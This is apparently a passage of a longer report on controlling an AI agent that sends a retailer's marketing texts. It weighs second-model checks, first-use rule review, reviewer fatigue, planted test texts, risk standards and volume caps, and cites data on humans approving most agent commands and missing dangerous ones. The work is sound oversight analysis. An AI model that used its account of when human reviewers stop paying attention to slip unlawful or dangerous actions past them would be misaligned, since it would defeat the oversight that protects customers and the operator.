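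A clearer display may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The retailer's reviewer would make the same mistake by reading a message carefully without opening the consent record.

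Warnings about specific cases appear to help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians. Half saw a note on the chatbot's general accuracy and, for each case, a colored light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true gain could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. The retailer could show its reviewer any objection from the second model. This wouldn't help with texts that both models misjudge, and the lack of an objection might make the reviewer less careful with those.

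The retailer should also make rejecting a text as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

### Reviewing each rule once

If an error comes from misreading a rule, one review of that rule can cover every text that depends on it. In the earlier extreme case, a misread rule makes all 15 texts that depend on it unlawful. A reviewer who reads all 300 texts and stops 90% of the unlawful ones leaves 1.5 violations on average.

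The retailer could instead have the agent record which rule it relies on and how it reads that rule, and escalate only the first text under each rule. If the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong readings and the retailer corrects them before the agent sends anything more, the average is again 1.5. This takes 20 reviews instead of 300.

The comparison assumes that a reviewer who accepts a wrong reading once would accept it every time. If the reviewer instead had a new 90% chance of catching the error in each text, reading all 300 would nearly always expose a wrong rule within the first two texts that relied on it. The retailer could get most of that benefit by having a second person review each rule independently, for 40 reviews in total. The second review is worth doing because mistakenly approving a rule lets through 15 unlawful texts instead of one.

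First-use review prevents far fewer violations when errors aren't tied to a particular rule. If the retailer's errors were all independent, 20 reviews would catch about one violation a month. The last section assumed that half of the 5.4 wrong permissions in the running example are stable misreadings. Under that assumption, reviewing each rule once would prevent about 2.4 violations and leave 12.6. First-use review also misses any rule that the agent never looks up.

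The method can also fail when the facts differ between cases. The agent may handle a customer who replied "stop" correctly and still mishandle one who opted out by email. Only 23% of the texts under an ignored rule would be unlawful. A reviewer who judged only the first text under each rule, and caught 90% of unlawful texts, would therefore detect about 21% of the ignored rules. The reviewer should judge the agent's reading of the rule and test it on several invented customers, including some whom the agent must not text.

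An approval also goes out of date when the law changes. If a reviewer approved the agent's reading of the FCC's opt-out rule in October, the approval would expire when the amended rule takes effect on November 25. Each approval should specify which version of the rule it covers and expire when that version does. The retailer should also repeat all twenty reviews when it changes the underlying model, since the new model may interpret the rules differently.

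The agent may also file an action under the wrong rule. For example, it might classify a parcel notice with a discount code as an informational message. The reviewer has already approved the agent's reading of the rule for informational messages, perhaps correctly, so nobody looks at the notice. The disagreements in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* were mostly about whether a rule applied, which suggests that this mistake could be common. The retailer could look for it by checking two random texts filed under each approved rule every month, along with some messages that the agent decided needed no review.

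### Staffing the reviews

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the basic constraint on staffing, which is that the number of reviews times the time per review can't exceed the time reviewers have. At ten minutes a review, reading all 300 marketing texts takes 50 hours a month. The table compares this with the other options and shows how many violations remain if reviewers catch 90% of the violations in the texts they review, and if they catch 39%, as the misled mammogram readers did. The trigger list selects 100 texts that contain 80% of the violations.

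| Scope of review | Reviews a month | Hours | Violations left (90% caught) | Violations left (39% caught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every action | 10,000 | 1,667 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| every message from the messaging tool | 1,500 | 250 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| every marketing text | 300 | 50 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| texts on the trigger list | 100 | 17 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| fixed program for 16 rules, then every text under the other four | 60 | 10 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
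| first use of each rule, running example | 20 | 3.3 | 12.6 | 13.9 |
| first use of each rule, if every violation came from a misread rule | 20 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 9.2 |

If one person can review carefully for about 80 hours a month, the retailer would need 21 people to check every action and three to check every message. One person could check all the marketing texts in a little over 40 hours. But a ten-minute review probably takes longer than a clerk would need to send the text by hand, so reviewing everything removes much of the reason for using an agent.

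Combining a fixed program with human review looks best on these numbers, but the four remaining rules are probably the hardest for both people and models.

The retailer can spend far more than ten minutes on each first-use review. If a lawyer spent an hour on each of the twenty rules, the reviews would total 20 hours. If the retailer tripled its campaigns without adding rules, reading every text would take 150 hours a month, but the first-use reviews would still total 20 hours.

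Handing work from an agent to a person takes time too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When people took over chats that the agent couldn't handle for technical reasons, service quality held up, but the chats lasted 19.1% longer than comparable ones that people handled from the start.

The retailer also can't judge its reviewers by how many violations they report. Of the 15 violations a month, they would report 13.5 if they caught 90% and about 6 if they caught 39%. A manager who saw that drop could easily conclude that the agent had improved.

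### When review becomes routine

Critics of human review say that people who approve an agent's work all day stop examining it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing also wears down the attention and skill reviewers need. It is a position paper, but other research gives the objection some support.

Most of the recent evidence comes from software, where a colleague usually reviews a proposed code change before it takes effect. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues couldn't measure whether the agents' code had improved, so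 some of the extra approvals may have been justified.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The number of code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes afterward, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But an unlawful text would be harder to notice than faulty code, because nothing stops working when the agent sends it.

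Reviewers appear to save their attention for riskier work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that accept some code without review, agents' changes to tests skipped review 69% of the time and their bug fixes 25% of the time. This makes sense only if people can tell which work is risky, which is hard with marketing texts because an unlawful one looks much like a lawful one.

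The most direct measurement comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Likewise, even a perfect reviewer of the retailer's 300 texts would approve 95% of them.

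Anthropic also tested reviewers with 1,053 dangerous commands, and they stopped 143, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. If reviewers caught violations at the 13.6% rate, the retailer's trigger list would still leave 13.4 of its 15 violations.

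Sending more actions to a tired reviewer can even let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the software escalated everything, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. But the retailer faces the same trade-off, because reading every text prevents more violations than the trigger list only if the reviewer's catch rate stays above 72%.

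One reply to the objection is to review the texts in smaller batches. On Turan's curve, a reviewer who read all 300 texts in one day would catch about 32% of the unlawful ones. At 15 texts a day over 20 working days, the same reviewer would catch all the unlawful ones if a night's rest restored full attention. Real reviewers make mistakes even when rested, so the gain would be smaller. The retailer would also have to plan its campaigns early enough to avoid a rush of reviews on the last day. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes limiting how often an agent can escalate, with a second approver or a narrower role for the agent when it sends too many requests.

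To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, the retailer can add unlawful texts to the queue and have the software block any that a reviewer approves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this kind of test, along with recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers change or reject a proposal.

With 20 planted texts a month, the retailer would spend another three hours and 20 minutes on reviews. If a reviewer caught 18, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%, but three such months would narrow the range to about 80% to 96%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that employers could use the results for surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure. The planted texts therefore need to look like the agent's real mistakes,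 or reviewers will learn to spot the tests.

Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Explanations from the AI helped only when checking its answer was easier than doing the task alone.

Hiding the agent's answer from reviewers is hard because the queue contains only texts that the agent wants to send. The retailer could mix in texts that the agent decided to withhold, which would also show where the agent is too strict. Reviewers may dislike the extra effort of judging 300 texts a month without the agent's answer. Hiding the answer is more practical for the twenty first-use reviews, where a lawyer can write out what the rule requires and then compare it with the agent's reading.

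## Judging whether the remaining risk is low enough

To decide whether its agent is safe enough to use, the retailer has to combine the effects of its controls. The table starts from 15 unlawful texts a month and is based on three assumptions. Retrieval halves the wrong-permission rate e. A second check stops half of the remaining errors, about the share that Demir's second model stopped. A human reviewer sees 80% of the errors that pass the second check and stops 90% of those, leaving 28%.

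The last column takes the extreme case in which a misread rule makes all 15 of its texts unlawful.

| Controls | Unlawful texts a month | Share of texts | Damages at $500 each | Chance of any violation, if each error covers a whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 5% | $7,500 | 64% |
| retrieval | 12.3 | 4.1% | $6,150 | 57% |
| second check | 7.5 | 2.5% | $3,750 | 40% |
| first-use human review | 4.2 | 1.4% | $2,100 | 25% |
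| retrieval and second check | 6.2 | 2.1% | $3,075 | 34% |
| retrieval and human review | 3.4 | 1.1% | $1,720 | 21% |
| second check and human review | 2.1 | 0.7% | $1,050 | 13% |
| all three | 1.7 | 0.6% | $860 | 11% |

Reviewing only the first text under each rule achieves the 72% reduction only if errors affect all the texts under a rule. In the running example, where errors have mixed causes, a reviewer would have to read the 100 texts on the trigger list each month to achieve that reduction.

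The second check and human review together leave an expected 2.1 violations and $1,050 in damages a month. Better retrieval would save only about another $190 a month, because the other two controls already catch most of the errors it prevents.

The average doesn't show how much a retailer would owe if an error got through. If the agent misreads a rule, it repeats the error every month until someone notices. Of 100 retailers with this agent and these controls, about 87 would have no violations in a year, and the other 13 would each send at least 180 unlawful texts and owe $90,000 or more.

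### Which inputs matter most

The 2.1 is proportional to both t and u, so a 10% error in either changes it by 10%. But some inputs could be wrong by far more. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the second check and human review in place.

| Input | Range | Violations left a month |
|---|---|---|
| touch rate t | 2.1% to 4.3%, the margin of error from labeling 1,000 actions | 1.5 to 3.0 |
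| unlawful-act rate u | 3% if the agent checks the law for every text, 17.7% if nobody reminds it of the law | 1.3 to 7.4 |
| errors that both controls miss | no more than chance would produce, or every error the reviewer misses | 2.1 to 4.2 |
| share of violations the reviewer catches | 90%, or 39% as with the misled mammogram readers | 2.1 to 5.2 |
| rules the lawyers overlooked | none, or enough to cover 60 more actions a month | 2.1 to 16 |

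Overlooked rules matter most because neither the second model nor the trigger list covers them, so all the extra violations would reach customers. The retailer would gain more by having a lawyer look for missing rules than by labeling another thousand actions to estimate t more precisely.

The unlawful-act rate u comes next, and it depends heavily on the instructions and sales targets that the retailer itself sets.

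Multiplying the two controls' miss rates assumes that they miss errors independently. If the second check also passes every error the reviewer misses, it adds nothing, and 4.2 violations a month remain. If that is true of only half of the reviewer's misses, about 3 remain. Several inputs can also be unfavorable at once. If nobody has reminded the agent of the law and the two controls miss the same errors, about 15 violations a month would remain, as many as the retailer expected with no controls.

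### Testing for rare violations

The retailer could test the claim that only 0.7% of its texts are unlawful by running the agent and both controls on a set of proposed texts. If it finds no violations in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* shows for side effects in small medical studies. For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.7%, the retailer needs about 430 trials without a violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a study with no side effects doesn't prove that a drug has none, and advises readers to ask how hard the researchers looked.

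The retailer can test fewer texts by using only those that would break a rule. These make up 23% of its proposals, or 69 a month, and the 2.1 violations are about 3% of those 69. Testing about 100 such texts would be enough if all of them were stopped.

Both numbers assume independent trials. If the agent applies each rule either always correctly or always incorrectly, the retailer would need to test 430 separate rules, but it has only 20. Even if the agent makes no errors on those 20, its error rate could still be as high as 14%, twenty times the rate the retailer wants to demonstrate.

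The 14% applies to rules the agent might meet in future, such as those of a state where the retailer starts selling next year. A lawyer can check the agent's reading of each of the retailer's present twenty rules, so the retailer doesn't need to infer anything about them from a sample.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator doesn't know whether a system fails once in 100 trials or once in 200. If 520 independent trials produce no failures, the odds on the higher rate fall by a factor of almost 14. If the possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result cuts the odds by only about a quarter, whereas a single failure would raise them by about half. When one rate is twice the other, a single failure in 520 trials is stronger evidence than no failures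 if the higher rate is below about one in 750.

Kaur also shows that a test's value depends on how well it separates good systems from bad ones. Suppose a bad system fails a test 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. Passing that test once is as much evidence that a system is good as passing about 4,400 ordinary prompts on which the bad system fails once in 1,000 and the good one half as often. For the retailer, such a test might present the agent with a proposed text to a customer who has opted out, while the agent is behind on its sales target.

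A firm may also be tempted to keep testing until its agent passes. A system that breaks a rule in 0.7% of trials has a 5% chance of completing 430 trials without a violation. If the retailer restarts the count after each failure without fixing the cause, the system has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this by giving an upper limit on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. The limit stays valid however often the tester checks it, so she can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. The idea comes from a 1953 method for estimating the share of animals that belong to species not yet observed, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals seen. If the retailer tested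 400 texts and found six kinds of failure, three of them only once, the chance of a new kind in the next text would, by that method, be about 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%, which is about two texts a month.

The method assumes that the agent's mix of tasks stays the same, so a new law or a new kind of campaign would require new tests. It also counts only the failures that the lawyers testing the agent recognize. If they don't know about a rule, they will count violations of it as successes, however many texts they test.

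Running the same test query many times can reveal problems that a single run would miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's chance of producing a harmful output. The highest chance rose predictably with the number of queries, so a tester can use the worst queries in a small test to forecast the highest chance in a much larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

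A factor of ten is too coarse for the retailer's budget, since if the estimate is 2.1 violations, the true number could be 0.2 or 21. The method is more useful for finding weak spots. An agent that wrongly sends a particular text in 4 runs out of 100 will usually pass a single test of that text, but repeated runs show the retailer which rule to look at.

### Standards for "low enough"

One possible standard is that the agent should break the law no more often than a competent person doing the same work. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) sets a similar standard for self-driving vehicles. A vehicle counts as traveling legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The main argument for this standard is that the public is no worse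 off. If the retailer insisted on a much stricter standard, it might keep using clerks who send more unlawful texts than the agent would.

The difficulty is deciding which humans to compare with. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, discusses three possible standards: matching a competent and careful driver, matching a driver who is never at fault in an accident, and beating the average driver. The government chose the first. It considers this stricter than the average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, and thinks a higher standard would delay the safety benefits. Some respondents thought the chosen standard was too low for machines that never get tired.

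The government also left out a numerical target, partly because the first deployments will be too small to show whether vehicles meet it. Instead, it lists behaviors to test, such as obeying traffic rules and anticipating hazards. The retailer is in the same position with twenty rules.

AI developers also compare their systems with inconsistent baselines, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The retailer could easily pick a flattering one. Hui and colleagues' untrained participants would have sent about 50 unlawful texts a month, so almost any agent would look good in comparison. Participants who got a reminder would have sent about 3, but there is so little data that the figure could be as high as 17. A better baseline would be the retailer's own clerks, tested on the same texts as the agent.

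Even a fair comparison of error rates doesn't show how many errors could share a single cause. Twenty clerks are unlikely to misread the same rule in the same month, but one agent that misreads it can repeat the error with every customer.

Under a second standard, the remaining risk is low enough if the expected cost of the violations is lower than the benefit of using the agent. At $1,050 a month, the cost probably would be lower. This standard lets the retailer compare every control in the same unit and avoid spending $10,000 to prevent a $500 loss. But the retailer gets the benefits while its customers receive the unlawful texts, and most of them will never sue.

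Company law may also forbid the reasoning. A Delaware judge wrote in 2011 that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", according to Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co*. The law firm disputes the judge's view and discusses an essay by the law professor William Moon that describes Nevada and the Cayman Islands as havens for corporate lawbreaking. Much depends on whether the company chose the violations. A company doesn't break the law by employing delivery drivers, even though it knows some of them will speed. A retailer that found a misread rule and left it alone because the texts were profitable would be much harder to defend.

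British safety regulation applies a stricter cost test, requiring firms to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a firm may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose the retailer's reviewer, at $40 an hour, reads the 100 texts on the trigger list. Reading all 300 would cost about $1,300 more a month and prevent 1.35 more violations, worth $675. This would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the stricter test the retailer might have to do it, because a cost of about twice the saving is arguably not grossly disproportionate.

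A third standard limits the chance of a very bad month. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The retailer could similarly refuse to run an agent with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending over 30 unlawful texts in a month. If twenty rules each govern an equal share of the 300 texts, the second check and human review reduce that chance to about 1 in 2,800, and the agent passes. If a single rule governs all 300, the agent has a 0.7% chance of making every text unlawful and fails, although the average is 2.1 violations in both cases.

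*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that firms state their tolerance as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That product is the same for these two cases, so the retailer needs a limit on the worst month as well as on the average. The framework also recommends that regulators set the tolerance through democratic processes. Otherwise, firms set it implicitly by choosing which safeguards to pay for.

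US regulators have done this for some telemarketing calls. The federal rule *Abusive telemarketing acts or practices*, in the eCFR, treats a call as abandoned if someone answers and no salesperson joins the line within two seconds. A telemarketer isn't liable for abandoned calls if it uses technology that keeps them to no more than 3% of answered calls and meets certain other conditions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted to preserve the use of automatic dialers, which can't avoid some abandoned calls, according to a notice on govinfo.

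The FTC originally applied the 3% limit to each day. In 2008 it moved to a 30-day period, because the daily limit effectively ruled out automatic dialing for small calling lists (that notice is also on govinfo). The retailer would have the same problem with a daily 3% cap. It sends about 15 texts each working day, so a daily cap would allow no violations, while a monthly cap would allow nine.

The same rules excuse a mistaken call to someone on a do-not-call list if the seller has written procedures, trains its staff, monitors compliance and uses a copy of the national registry no more than 31 days old. The excuse depends on the seller's care rather than its error rate, so it suits small firms, which can't collect enough data to prove a low rate. But a firm could meet every condition and still make many mistakes. The rules contain no such excuse for calling outside the permitted hours or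 for threatening people.

Some offenses may deserve no tolerance at all, such as defrauding customers or texting someone again after she has complained. A fixed prohibition is easier to explain and harder for a sales manager to weaken. But no test can prove that an agent never commits an offense, and an agent that refused to run any risk could hardly act. The retailer can partly solve this problem by making the offense impossible instead of trying to prove that the agent won't commit it. For example, software can remove opted-out customers from the list before the agent sees it, so the only remaining risk comes from opt-outs that nobody recorded.

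### Limits that help at any error rate

All of these standards rely on estimates that could be badly wrong. The retailer can also limit the damage without knowing how often its agent errs.

The evidence on which controls would reach an agent's mistakes comes mainly from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. It judged that an independent checker reading evidence the agents had ignored could have reached the error in 74% of the runs. Limits on the task set at the start could have done so in 67%, checks of the agents' beliefs against the actual state of the world in 43%, rules that stop a stuck agent in 40%, and human review in 33%.

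A language model made these judgments by reading the records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The runs were sandboxed questions and programming tasks, with no people involved and almost no effects on outside systems. The ranking may therefore be quite different for an agent that texts customers.

Two other findings are more useful to the retailer. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next step but kept the mistaken belief behind the error. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the other 60, the fault usually lay in a plan or an instruction that the agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent's state also can't recall a text that a customer has already read, and the paper cites cases in which a restored agent could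 repeat a payment.

So the retailer needs limits that apply before the agent acts. A volume cap is the simplest. Suppose one consent rule governs all 300 texts and the agent misreads it. If the software allows only 30 texts under a new reading of any rule until a person approves that reading, the worst month costs $15,000 instead of $150,000. The cap works just as well if a fault makes the agent send the same campaign ten times. However, it delays some lawful texts.

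A delay before an irreversible act helps only if someone uses the time. Holding a text campaign overnight lets the reviewer see it or a customer's opt-out arrive before the texts go out. Sending three texts and waiting for complaints would achieve much less, because if 5% of people who receive an unlawful text complain, three unlawful texts would produce a complaint only 14% of the time.

Complaints become more useful as texts accumulate under one rule. At the same 5% complaint rate, the first complaint about a misread rule arrives after an average of 20 unlawful texts, or about six weeks. By then the retailer owes $10,000. It owes about $20,000 if it waits for a second complaint, and $90,000 if nobody acts for a year. Some customers will also complain about lawful texts. If 0.5% do, the retailer receives about 1.4 such complaints a month, few enough to investigate each one. It could have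 a person check the rule after the first complaint and let software pause all texts under that rule after the second.

The retailer should fix these numbers in advance, before a manager has a campaign to defend. Medical researchers do this in drug and supplement trials. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938 and Effects on Biomarkers* describes a trial in which 30 people would take a probiotic for 56 days. The researchers would halt the trial for a safety review after 29 cases of fever but only 3 of sepsis. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act is stricter and lets the government suspend a vehicle's authorization after a single traffic infraction. The retailer could pause a rule after one text to a customer who had already complained, but allow a few more when the texts were sent minutes after closing time.

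A person should approve a corrected reading of the rule before the agent restarts, because an agent that merely tries again will probably repeat the mistake. While the rule is paused, the retailer should also look up every text already sent under it, because for each complaint, about nineteen other customers probably received an unlawful text and said nothing.
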